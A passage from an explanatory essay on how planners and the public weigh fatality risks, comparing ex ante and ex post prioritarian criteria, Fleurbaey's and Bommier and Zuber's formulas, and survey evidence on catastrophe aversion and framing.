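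The reply has two weaknesses. First, if a planner may add anything to the description of an outcome, almost any pattern of choice can satisfy the axiom. Second, the usual derivation of expected utility assumes that any outcome can occur with any probability, which isn't true of the enriched outcomes. "Ann dies after a fair toss" can never be certain from the start, because it implies that she once had a one-half chance of living. The derivation therefore doesn't extend to these outcomes without further argument.

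Broome's other conclusion, about risk proneness, still holds despite the reply. A planner's preference for more equal independent risks does not by itself show whether the planner accepts large accidents or is averse to them, as the planner with weights on deaths and equal chances is.

The approaches differ in which of Keeney's assumptions they drop. None requires risks to be independent, and all take into account something besides the number of deaths, but only some keep expected utility.

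| Approach | Does the planner maximise expected utility? |
|---|---|
| Keeney and Winkler | Yes, with equality of chances as one of the attributes |
| Sarin | For deaths and outcomes, but not for chances |
| Fishburn and Straffin | Not necessarily; a complete and continuous ranking is enough |
| Gajdos and colleagues | Not necessarily; a complete and continuous ranking is enough |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | No; only each person's own well-being is averaged |
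| Fair chances as part of the outcome | Yes, in form |

### Equal chances and unequal ends

The remaining objection to ex ante prioritarianism is that it ignores how people end up. Rheinberger and Treich point out that an ex ante planner considers the difference in final outcomes between the coin toss and the shared fate irrelevant. Fleurbaey reports the same complaint from the other side of the debate, that people's expected utilities don't reflect the inequalities that may follow after they take the risk.

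The omission is most troubling when the planner already knows that somebody will die. Suppose exactly one person in a group of a thousand will die. If nobody knows who, everyone has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival, and with the square root as g, the total is about 0.5 lower than under complete safety. If the victim is known, the total is 1 lower. The planner would therefore treat the death as about half as bad just because the victim is unknown, although one person dies either way.

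Adler and colleagues describe the same feature as a preference for helping identified victims over statistical ones, and some people find that preference reasonable. It fits the rule of rescue, the idea that people in great danger have a special claim to help. But the planner knows in advance that an unknown victim will die just as a named one would, and theories that judge final outcomes start from that fact.

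## Why does concern for equal outcomes favour shared deaths?

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four that has to fly and can choose among four aircraft. One aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Rheinberger and Treich quote his conclusion that it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together. If the defective aircraft is certain to crash, each person's risk is one quarter however the family divides among the planes. If they take separate planes, one will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-quarters chance that nobody dies and a one-quarter chance that all four die, leaving none of them to grieve. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, call the preference for flying together a common-fate preference.

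Grief could explain the family's preference even for a planner who simply adds up well-being, so the preference doesn't yet show that equal outcomes matter. If a life is worth 1, death 0, and a life after losing a relative 0.8, four separate planes give a total of 2.4, while a single plane gives 3 on average. If the passengers were instead four strangers who wouldn't miss one another, a planner who still wanted them on the same plane would need some other reason. One possibility is that it is bad in itself if some people live while others die.

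### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey built a formula around this concern, called the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each state of the world, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The planner then averages these levels over the states, weighted by their probabilities. In the most familiar version, the equal level for a state is

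g⁻¹([g(u₁) + … + g(u_N)] / N),

where u₁ is the first person's final well-being, g is a strictly concave function and g⁻¹ undoes it.

If g is the square root, the equal level is 1 if Ann and Bob both live and 0 if both die. If only one lives, it is (1/2)², or 0.25. This is below their average well-being of 0.5 because the planner dislikes inequality.

| Prospect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
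| Named victim | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin-toss victim | 1 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent risks | 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0 | 0.375 |
| Shared fate | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 | 0.5 |

If the only possible outcomes are life and death, the formula depends just on the number of deaths. With the square root, the equal level after d deaths among N people is (1 − d/N)², which is convex in d. A planner who uses the formula therefore meets all the conditions of Keeney's theorem and has the resulting preferences, including one for correlated deaths. Fleurbaey notes that under his approach, as under Keeney's, it is worse to concentrate risk on a few people. This is true when risks are independent, but not when a coin toss picks the victim instead of the victim being known in advance.

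In a group of a hundred, the same planner would accept almost a 2 per cent chance that everyone dies to avoid one certain death, although this nearly doubles the expected number of deaths. Stronger aversion to inequality raises this figure, to about 9.6 per cent if g is the 0.1th power. Fleurbaey also allows an extreme version, in which the planner compares prospects first by the expected well-being of whoever turns out worst off. When the only outcomes are life and death, the planner therefore maximises the chance that nobody dies, and would choose a 99 per cent chance of losing all hundred people over the certain loss of one.

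### From three requirements to the formula

Fleurbaey derives the general form of the criterion from three requirements:

- If everyone is better off in one riskless situation than in another, the first is better.
- If one prospect leads to a better outcome than another in every state of the world, it is the better prospect.
- If people always end up equally well off, whatever happens, the planner should follow their common expected well-being.

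The proof replaces the actual distribution in each state with its equal level. By the second requirement, this can't change the value of the prospect, apart from a technicality about ties. No state now contains any inequality, so everyone faces the same risk, and by the third requirement the planner must take the expected value.

The same steps explain the preference for shared deaths. The coin toss always leaves one person alive and one dead, so it is as good as a certain well-being of 0.25 for each person. The shared fate never produces inequality, so the planner values it as Ann and Bob do, at 0.5. Anyone who accepts the three requirements and thinks that one life and one death are worse than two people with a well-being of 0.5 each must prefer the shared fate.

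Much of the argument depends on that last judgement, which is easier to assess in years. Suppose well-being is proportional to remaining years of life, and a full life means forty more. With the square root, a situation in which Ann lives forty years and Bob dies now is only as good as one in which each lives ten. A utilitarian would consider it as good as one in which each lives twenty. Utilitarians also satisfy all three requirements, and are indifferent among the four prospects.

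The second requirement rules out the ex ante approach of the previous section. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either benefit people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Both final distributions are much worse than the present one. But if nobody's expected well-being falls, an ex ante egalitarian considers the change harmless, despite knowing that either result will be judged terrible.

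A version with Ann and Bob is just as awkward. Suppose tossing a coin between them lowers the survivor's well-being from 1 to 0.8. The outcome is then worse than if a victim had been named, whoever loses the toss. Yet an ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root values the toss at 1.26 and naming a victim at 1. Defenders of fair chances can again count the chance as part of the outcome. Fleurbaey accepts this in principle and assumes that the well-being figures already include it.

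### When everyone prefers the lottery

The main drawback of Fleurbaey's criterion is that it can lead a planner to reject the option everyone prefers given their own chances of survival. Suppose the planner must choose between a lottery that kills exactly one of Ann and Bob and a shared danger with a 70 per cent chance of killing both. Each has a 50 per cent chance of survival in the lottery and a 30 per cent chance under the shared danger, so both prefer the lottery. The lottery also causes fewer expected deaths, 1 instead of 1.4. But with the square root, the lottery is worth 0.25 and the shared danger 0.3, so the planner chooses the shared danger.

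Fleurbaey replies that this kind of agreement rests on ignorance. In his example, a coin toss gives one person a well-being of 4 and the other 0, while the alternative gives each person 2. Both are indifferent beforehand, but only because neither knows who will win. The planner already knows that one will win and one will lose, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which. By choosing 2 for each, the planner gives priority to what the loser would want if fully informed. Welfare economists normally put informed preferences above uninformed ones, and Fleurbaey sees no reason to make an exception for risk.

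This reply is good when the alternative is certain and equal, but much less convincing when the alternative is a shared danger. Suppose Ann and Bob learn everything, including who would win the lottery and whether the shared danger would kill them. If it would, the winner prefers the lottery, and the loser dies either way. If it would not, the loser prefers the shared danger, and the winner lives either way. Their informed preferences don't conflict in either case, so the planner can't be taking the loser's side against the winner. There is a 70 per cent chance that full information would give one of them a reason to choose the lottery and the other no reason to object.

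A conflict does arise if they learn the result of the lottery but not whether the shared danger would strike. The loser would then swap certain death for a 30 per cent chance of survival, and the winner would refuse. So the reply works here only if there is some reason to resolve one uncertainty and not the other. Without such a reason, the case for the shared danger has to rest on the three requirements and on how bad it is for one person to live while another dies.

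### Why a simple sum is neutral

Ex post prioritarianism is a simpler way to judge final outcomes. The planner applies a concave function g to each person's final well-being, adds up the results in each state and averages over the states. If g is the square root, or any other concave function that assigns 0 to death and 1 to life, all four prospects have a value of 1, so the planner is neutral about both catastrophe and how individual risks are distributed.

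This is because the formula is separable, meaning it is a sum with one term for each person. Bob's survival therefore adds the same amount whether Ann lives or dies. The coin-toss victim, independent risks and the shared fate differ only in how likely Ann and Bob are to survive together, so a formula can distinguish them only if one person's survival affects the value of the other's. Fleurbaey's criterion can do so because saving Bob adds 0.75 if Ann lives and 0.25 if she dies.

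Hammitt and Treich describe a family of formulas that allow this. The planner adds up the terms for each state, applies a second function, h, to the total, and then averages across states. The planner is catastrophe averse if h is concave and catastrophe accepting if it is convex. Fleurbaey's criterion averages the terms within each state instead of adding them, and uses the inverse of g as h. This inverse is convex because g is concave.

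A dislike of unequal outcomes therefore does not by itself produce a preference for shared deaths. Attitudes to inequality depend on g and attitudes to catastrophe depend on h, and the two are linked only by the requirement to follow people's preferences when they all share a fate. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a well-being of 0.3 for certain, or face the shared fate, which gives each an expected well-being of 0.5. Both prefer the shared fate, and neither option can produce inequality. But an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root chooses 0.3 for certain, because √0.3 is about 0.55, while the square root of well-being averages 0.5 per person under the shared fate. Fleurbaey considers this paternalism hard to justify, and using the inverse of g removes it. A planner who is willing to be paternalistic about shared risks can be averse to both unequal outcomes and catastrophe.

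### When unaffected people matter

A drawback of giving up separability is that people whom a policy doesn't affect can change its value. Fleurbaey discusses three kinds of hazard that threaten two members of a larger population. The first kills exactly one of them, the second may kill each independently, and the third kills both or neither. He concludes that removing the first is most valuable and removing the third least valuable. How much the kind of hazard matters depends on who else is counted. The table gives the value of removing each hazard, using the square root.

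| Hazard to Ann and Bob | Nobody else counted | 98 others, all safe and well |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one dies | 0.75 | 0.01990 |
| Independent risks of one half | 0.625 | 0.01985 |
| Both die or neither does | 0.5 | 0.01980 |

If only Ann and Bob count, removing the first hazard is worth 50 per cent more than removing the last. With 98 safe bystanders, it is worth half a per cent more. If those bystanders were alive but had a well-being of 0, the difference would again be 50 per cent. How strongly the planner prefers that Ann and Bob live or die together therefore depends on how well other people's lives are going, which is hard to defend.

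Past generations raise the same problem, since they are the only part of the population certain to face no further risk. It seems odd that their well-being should affect which risks people take now. Fleurbaey shows that this is difficult to avoid without giving up the concern for equality altogether. Three options that depend on a coin toss illustrate the difficulty.

| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
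|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 |
| They gamble together | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 |

If Ann gambles alone, she expects slightly more than 2 and Bob is unaffected, so a planner who ignores unaffected people ranks her gamble above no gamble. If they gamble together, each expects only 1.99, so the planner ranks the joint gamble below no gamble and therefore below Ann's. But whichever way the coin lands, the joint gamble produces almost the same total well-being as Ann's and no inequality, so a planner who dislikes inequality prefers its outcome. Under the second requirement, the planner then cannot rank the joint gamble below Ann's.

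Fleurbaey considers a planner who always respects a group's preferences when its members share the same risk and everyone else's well-being is certain. He proves that this planner must maximise a weighted sum of expected well-being, and he calls the result a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general.

Fleurbaey offers several points that make the role of ancestors less troubling. Under some versions of his criterion, later generations may take any risk that could not leave them worse off than their ancestors, which resembles familiar ideas about sustainability. A planner could also leave past generations out. The evaluation would then depend on when it is made, but he expects this to cause few inconsistencies in practice. These points don't explain why the well-being of living bystanders should affect how a planner compares two hazards to Ann and Bob.

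In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) found that only two kinds of versions of the criterion make the well-being of the dead irrelevant. One is utilitarian, and the other has a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual well-being stays within certain limits.

### A multiplicative function that can go either way

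Multiplication can also produce the opposite attitude to shared deaths. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed the function

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εu_N)],

where ε is a number other than zero and εu is below 1 for every possible level of well-being. They had in mind generations that might never exist, but Rheinberger and Treich apply the function to deaths. For Ann and Bob, it gives an expected value of 1 − εq in each of the four prospects, where q is the chance that both die. A positive ε therefore makes the planner catastrophe averse, and a negative one makes the planner catastrophe accepting.

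| Prospect | Ex post prioritarian | Fleurbaey | Bommier and Zuber, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Coin-toss victim | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Independent risks | 1 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Shared fate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With a positive ε, the planner prefers the certain death of a named person to equal, independent risks. Bommier and Zuber acknowledge that the planner would similarly rather sacrifice the last generation for certain than accept a 50% chance that the last two generations both exist and a 50% chance that neither does.

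Bommier and Zuber disagree with Fleurbaey partly about when a planner should defer to people's own preferences. Fleurbaey requires deference when everyone shares the same fate. Bommier and Zuber require it when risks are independent, and they let the planner take a different view of correlated risks. Suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob each either a certain well-being of 0.45 or a one-half chance of survival. Both would prefer the chance, which is worth 0.5. With the functions in the table, Fleurbaey's planner lets them take it if they share one fate but not if their risks are independent. Bommier and Zuber's planner lets them take it only if their risks are independent.

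Under the multiplicative function, past generations can't change the ranking of the options, because a person whose well-being is certain contributes a fixed positive factor to the product. This limits the general worry about giving up separability. People the policy doesn't affect matter only if their own fates are uncertain, because the policy may then change how often they survive together with the people it does affect.

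The size of ε is harder to settle because it has to be chosen for a particular population. A value of 1/2 looks moderate for two people but is extreme for a hundred, since the planner would let ninety people die for certain to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all hundred. With ε at 0.01, one certain death is about as bad as a 0.58 per cent chance that everyone dies, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral planner.

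Catastrophe aversion also affects how this planner treats the future. Bommier and Zuber consider a world that may end in any period with probability p. They show that the planner discounts the future at the rate

p + (1 − p)εu,

where u is the well-being of each generation. If p is 0.1 per cent and εu is 1 per cent, the discount rate is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the risk of extinction. The planner treats every generation impartially, but wants to avoid the outcome in which a few generations make sacrifices for descendants who never live. In this model, the risk of extinction is outside the planner's control. A stronger aversion to catastrophe therefore leads the planner to invest less in later generations, which is not what one might expect from someone worried about the end of the world.

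### Which aims fit together when the outcome is life or death?

Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, found that aims about people's chances (ex ante) and aims about their final outcomes (ex post) conflict less widely when each person either lives or dies than when well-being can take many values. A planner can therefore respect more of these aims together. Bovens and Fleurbaey started with two people whose risks are independent, then extended the analysis to larger groups and dependent risks.

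If people care only about survival, everyone prefers one policy to another only if it gives each of them a better chance of survival. When their risks are independent, lowering all of them reduces the chance that deaths will reach any given number. Any planner who prefers fewer deaths to more will therefore agree with a unanimous population, whether the planner's utility function over deaths is convex or concave. With independent risks, Fleurbaey's planner can also favour both equal outcomes and more equal risks. Diamond's objection about fair lotteries doesn't arise, because a coin toss between two people makes their fates dependent.

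Independence doesn't remove Keeney's conflict, which affects how a planner would use a limited budget. Suppose Ann's risk of death is 1/2, Bob's is 1/4, and the planner can lower one of these risks by 0.1. With Fleurbaey's criterion and the square root, helping Ann adds 0.0625 and helping Bob adds 0.05, so the planner helps Ann, who is at greater risk. With Bommier and Zuber's function and ε at 1/2, helping Ann still adds 0.0625, but helping Bob adds 0.075. The catastrophe-averse planner therefore helps Bob, although he is already safer, because this raises the chance that somebody survives by more than helping Ann would.

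If the risks can be dependent, both planners can again overrule a unanimous population. Suppose the choice is between letting a coin toss decide which of Ann and Bob dies and exposing them to a shared danger that kills both or neither. Ann and Bob would each choose the shared danger if its chance of killing them is below 50 per cent. Fleurbaey's planner would choose it if that chance is below 75 per cent, and Bommier and Zuber's only if it is below a third.

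### Bovens's four concerns

Bovens asks which feature of a prospect worries a planner, rather than looking for one formula that every planner should accept. In his food safety examples, contaminated milk might cause an outbreak that kills everyone who drinks it, isolated deaths across the whole population, or deaths only among the elderly. He represents these cases with three people and one expected death. Under correlated risk, all three die with probability one third. Under anti-correlated risk, exactly one dies, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Under focused risk, one particular person dies.

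Bovens uses the same square-root calculation in four ways, to penalise differences between people within a state, between the average outcomes of different states, between people's expected well-being, or between the possible outcomes for a single person.

| What the planner wants to avoid | Focused | Anti-correlated | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | 4/9 | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| Catastrophe | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
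| Unequal chances | 4/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Risk to individuals | 2/3 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

The first row is Fleurbaey's criterion, and the second reverses its ranking. If the planner holds both concerns equally strongly, they cancel out and all three prospects are worth 4/9. This is ex post prioritarianism in another form. Its neutrality about shared deaths can therefore reflect either two equal and opposing concerns or the absence of both.

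The last row ranks focused risk first because it leaves nobody facing uncertainty, not even the person who is certain to die. Bovens finds this inhumane for contaminated food, but he thinks focused risk can be preferable elsewhere. Suppose base-jumping and urban cycling cause equal numbers of deaths. The base-jumping deaths fall on a few people who chose a very dangerous sport, so he considers it reasonable to spend the money on protecting cyclists. He considers this reasonable also when the cyclists share a risk because they all cross a weak bridge.

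Bovens uses anti-correlated risk to stand for independent risks too, arguing that both raise the same moral issues. But the two differ in how unequal and how catastrophic their outcomes are. Three independent risks of one third would score about 0.52 in the first row and 0.62 in the second, in both cases between the scores for the anti-correlated and correlated prospects.

A planner may also combine the concerns, giving each a strength γ. A strength of zero means no concern, and 1/2 gives the square-root calculation. Bovens then takes a weighted sum of the ex ante and ex post values. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches. Strong aversion to catastrophe, which Bovens illustrates with a strength of 3/2, raises a more specific difficulty. He assigns a value of zero to the worst outcome the policy could have, so with a strength of 1 or more, any state in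 which everyone dies reduces the whole ex post value to zero, whether its probability is one third or one in a billion.

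## Are people and safety rules averse to catastrophe?

Most people who answer surveys about risks to life are not averse to catastrophe in the technical sense, but some safety rules reflect such aversion. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that put members of the public, students or officials in the position of a planner. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance and three to catastrophe aversion, while three are mixed. The choices are hypothetical, and most involve fewer than a thousand lives. The studies also differ in what they hold fixed, and some of the 13 are weak evidence about large accidents.

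### Questions that keep individual risks equal

The cleanest test of catastrophe aversion compares two prospects with the same individual risks and the same expected number of deaths. Hammerton and colleagues posed such a choice, between one certain, unidentified death among 100 people and an independent 1 per cent risk of death for each of them. Of their 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain death. A concern for equal chances can't explain this answer. It is therefore evidence of catastrophe aversion, though only of a mild kind, because the independent risks rarely kill many people.

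Keller and Sarin (1988) got the opposite result in *Equity in Social Risk*, where 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks, according to Rheinberger and Treich. Only 21 per cent chose the certain death, compared with 85 per cent in the other study, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Either the two groups were very different, or something other than the distribution of deaths affected their answers.

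Rheinberger and Treich, who call the certain death a "sacrifice", suggest that people dislike dooming someone. A participant could reject the certain death for that reason, without having any view about large accidents.

Another candidate comes from Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, which separates an aversion to large numbers of deaths from an aversion to collective fates. People with the second aversion want each person to "spin their own wheel", and they dislike a single event that settles the matter for a whole group. She compares three hazards to 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

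- Everyone has an independent risk of 1 in 1,000.
- There is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone has a risk of 1 in 100, and otherwise nobody is at risk.
- There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies.

Both aversions favour the first hazard, so a preference for it doesn't show which one a person has. They favour different options in Hammerton's question, because when exactly one person must die, a single draw settles everyone's fate but the toll can't exceed one. Keller and Sarin's participants may therefore have chosen independent risks because they disliked the collective draw, rather than because they accepted a wider spread of deaths.

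A more recent study, Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, offers a much starker contrast between death tolls. Some participants read about a captain who finds 50 people on an island in a storm. The captain can either attempt a rescue with a 90 per cent chance of saving all 50 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody, or save exactly 45 people chosen by lot. Each person's chance of survival is 90 per cent in both cases. A second version replaced the 90 per cent chance with 10 per cent and the 45 survivors with five. Other participants read about a toxic gas that they could either disperse over 50 people or concentrate on some of them, with the same probabilities.

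Yeo asked which option was morally required, or whether either was permissible. Earlier studies had asked what people preferred, but someone may be too squeamish to prefer the option they think is right. In both the rescue and the gas case, the least popular answer was that the option with the certain toll was required, the answer a catastrophe-averse person would give. But about half of the 400 participants failed an attention check, and among the remaining 201, the three answers did not differ significantly from an even split. The study is therefore better evidence that people disagree than that any one attitude prevails. Yeo also found no sign that answers depended on whether the chance of success was 10 or 90 per cent, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have detected only a large difference.

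Yeo then asked about a single person, who could have either nine more years of life for certain or a 90 per cent chance of ten years. When the choice was between two antidotes, the cautious answer was about as common as the others. This hints that people may be more cautious with one person's years than with many people's lives, but Yeo did not test this difference directly.

*Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* (2018) also covers rescues. Participants read about fires, air crashes and marine accidents, and tended to choose the risky option.

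### Experiments with money

Researchers can use real stakes if the losses are small sums of money. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, Manghi and Di Cagno (2025) gave each participant 20 euros and a 5 per cent chance of losing it. That chance was the same whether each participant had a separate draw or a single draw decided for the whole group. The 91 participants were willing to pay an average of 2.21 euros to remove the separate risk but only 1.92 euros to remove the shared one. Rheinberger and Treich report a similar result from a 2014 experiment on insurance.

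Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that people take some comfort in facing a danger together. But their participants were protecting their own money, and a person who finds shared losses easier to bear might still want a government to prevent them. The same participants said they would spend about 54,000 of an imaginary 100,000 euros to eliminate a risk of fatal illness, and about 42,000 to eliminate a risk of nuclear war. That comparison is much less informative, because the two hazards differ in many ways besides the number of people they affect.

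In other experiments, participants choose between two coin tosses. One gives both players 5 dollars or both 50, and the other gives one player 5 and the other 50. Anyone who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to choose the first. Rheinberger and Treich found conflicting results. In one experiment, people took much more risk when the players would end up equal, but two others did not support this. Rohde and Rohde (2015) observed choices consistent with collective risk seeking, and they suggest that a reluctance to take responsibility may explain them.

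Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in Britain for *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They found that people were more averse to inequality in society's life satisfaction than to risks to their own, which gives some support to the idea that unequal outcomes matter a great deal. A planner with that attitude might favour shared fates, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the survey did not ask about death tolls.

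### When fairness looks like acceptance of catastrophe

Keller and Sarin also asked their participants to divide a serum among 100 islanders threatened by a fatal disease. Without it, each islander has a 15 per cent risk of death. Equal doses would lower everyone's risk to 10 per cent. Giving the 50 northerners double doses would lower their risk to 5 per cent and leave the 50 southerners at 15 per cent. The risks are independent, and ten people die on average either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

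Equal doses are also the more catastrophic option, as Keeney's theorem implies, so Rheinberger and Treich count this answer as catastrophe acceptance. The label is technically correct but misleading, because the standard deviation of the number of deaths is only slightly higher with equal doses (3.00) than with unequal ones (2.96). Someone who strongly disliked large accidents could easily accept that increase for the sake of fairness. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers almost perfectly matched people's preferences.

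Changing the question so that the islanders drew lots for the 50 double doses would separate the two motives. Each islander would have a 10 per cent risk before the draw, and the number of deaths would vary less than with equal doses. A participant who chose equal doses in the original question but double doses in this one would have made the original choice out of fairness.

Keller and Sarin concluded that people consider both equal chances and equal outcomes when they judge fairness. They also found that the distribution of benefits matters, so people may prefer unequal risks if those who face more danger receive enough in return. Most of the other surveys leave out benefits.

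### Many small accidents or one large one

Analysts have often proposed that the social cost of an accident with N deaths should be proportional to N^α, where α is above 1. If α is 2, an accident that kills ten people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Slovic and colleagues disputed this view in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984). They asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. Rheinberger and Treich report that over 70 per cent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10 per cent.

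This result seems to favour an α below 1, but Slovic and colleagues argued that there is too little justification for using any function of the number of deaths, partly because people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A small accident that reveals an unknown danger could therefore matter more than a large one with a familiar cause.

Signals may also explain the answers to a 1995 survey by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes about the London Underground. They asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. 20 per cent thought the single accident worse, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents worse. When participants had to assign a safety budget to one kind of accident, 23 per cent chose large ones.

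The first of these questions involves no gamble. The same number of people die in both cases, so a planner whose utility depends only on total deaths would be indifferent. The answers show that people judge each accident individually as well as the total number of deaths. A passenger who hears of 25 separate fatal accidents may reasonably conclude that the railway is badly run, whereas one disaster could be bad luck.

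Participants in a 2010 study of road accidents by Christoph Rheinberger reasoned in much this way. They thought a planner should be held accountable for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random acts. Rheinberger had them choose repeatedly between safety policies that led to accidents of different sizes and frequencies. From their choices, he estimated that the social cost of an accident grew with the 0.84th power of the number of deaths. On that estimate, one accident that kills six people is about as bad as 4.5 accidents that kill one person each. The study covered accidents of about this size, so it doesn't show how the same people would judge an accident with 600 deaths.

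Two studies, one of them also by Rheinberger, used a different method to estimate the same power. Participants stated the number of deaths that would make two gambles equally bad, and the researchers used this number in the next question. A mistake in an early answer therefore affects the later ones. In both studies, most participants' answers implied a power below 1.

The preference for preventing small accidents may be weaker among officials. In a 2012 Swedish study of traffic safety by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person. Among public administrators, about 40 per cent preferred to prevent small accidents, 40 per cent large ones, and 20 per cent had no preference.

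### Who is averse to catastrophe?

The strongest aversion among officials appears in a small French study from 1991. Philippe Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior administrators what probability would make a larger accident as bad as a one-in-ten chance of an accident with ten deaths. A neutral person would say 1 in 100 for 100 deaths and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 deaths, because each then has one expected death. Lower answers indicate catastrophe aversion, and the administrators' answers showed strong aversion. Rheinberger and Treich advise caution, since these officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

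Besides Hammerton's, one other study found aversion. In 2006 Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues asked people to choose between policies that reduced deaths from fossil fuels and from nuclear accidents, with possible tolls of 4,000 to 20,000. People considered how many would die if an accident happened, but not how likely it was. This counts as catastrophe aversion, because someone who ignores probabilities will always find the larger accident worse. But it isn't clear that people weighed a small chance of many deaths against a larger chance of few and found the first worse.

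Nuclear accidents also frighten people for reasons unrelated to the death toll. For example, individuals have little control over them, whereas drivers have some control over their risk on the road. The contrast between Itaoka's results and Rheinberger's may therefore reflect the difference between nuclear power and driving as much as the difference between large and small death tolls.

Public priorities are an equally uncertain guide to catastrophe aversion. Governments may spend heavily on preventing terrorism, for example, although road accidents kill more people. Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 Americans to compare pairs drawn from 100 life-threatening risks, and argues that their priorities do not come from a mistaken belief that terrorists kill more people than drivers do. People also have views about which victims most deserve protection and where government should intervene. A demand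 for more spending on a hazard that can kill many people at once is therefore not, by itself, evidence of catastrophe aversion.

### Framing and large numbers

A change of wording can reverse the majority's choice even when the numbers stay the same. In the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. People choose between a programme with a certain result and one that is a gamble.

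| Description | Certain option | Gamble | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | Gamble, 78% |
| Lives saved | 200 people live | 1/3 chance that 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | Certain option, 72% |

If each version describes the outcomes completely, the two rows present the same choice, yet people seem to accept catastrophe when they read about deaths and to be averse to it when they read about survivors. Dozens of replications have confirmed this pattern. Most surveys about fatal accidents describe deaths, the wording that favours the gamble, so framing may explain some of their evidence for catastrophe acceptance.

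Yeo discusses a rival explanation by the psychologist David Mandel. The statement that 200 people will be saved does not mention the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. The certain options in the two descriptions would then be different, and people could reasonably choose differently. Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the description covered everyone's fate. In a 2001 study by James Druckman, 68 per cent of people chose the certain option when he mentioned only survivors, 23 per cent when he mentioned only deaths, and 43 per cent when he gave both numbers. With a complete description, people are fairly evenly divided, as they were in Yeo's own study.

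Support for a safety measure can also depend on whether its benefit is described in terms of deaths or individual risks. Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *An investigation into procedure (in)variance in the valuation of mortality risk reductions*, asked people how much they would pay for public safety measures. Support was much stronger when the benefit was described as deaths avoided than as the equivalent reduction in mortality risk. A regulator who consults the public could therefore get different answers about the same measure, depending on the wording.

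People also find it hard to respond in proportion to large numbers. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues, participants were largely insensitive to the number of lives a programme would save when many more were at risk. The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with how a fixed increase in brightness is harder to notice when a light is already bright. If the thousandth death affects people less than the first, they will judge an accident with 1,000 deaths to be less than ten times as bad as one with 100, and their answers will fit a convex utility function over deaths.

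It matters whether this is a considered judgement or a failure of feeling. A person who believes each additional death is less bad than the one before has an opinion that a planner might take into account. Someone who can't picture 1,000 deaths might reject their answer once they noticed what it implied. Few of these surveys can distinguish the two, because participants make a choice without being asked to reconsider it.

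A different bias should push people towards catastrophe aversion. In gambles with money, people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. On average, Manghi and Di Cagno's participants treated a 5 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 16 per cent. If people did the same with lives, they would treat rare disasters as more likely than they are and be keener to prevent them. Most studies found the opposite, so Rheinberger and Treich think other psychological factors probably outweigh this bias.

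### Limits on individual risk

Safety regulators commonly use two kinds of limit, which correspond roughly to the two aims in Keeney's theorem. One, a limit on individual risk, caps any one person's chance of dying from a hazard. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the limit of tolerable risk at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Dutch law sets a limit of 1 in a million a year for homes near hazardous industrial sites.

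Such limits promote equity because they protect the most exposed people first. They don't require equality, since two people may face very different risks if both are below the limit. They also don't restrict how deaths are correlated. If 10,000 people live near a plant and the limit on each person's risk of death is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit allows either a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all of them die together or 10,000 independent risks that cause about one death a year.

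Standard cost-benefit analysis counts only expected deaths, so it would not distinguish between these two cases either. Regulators who want to restrict large accidents need another kind of rule.

### Limits on large accidents

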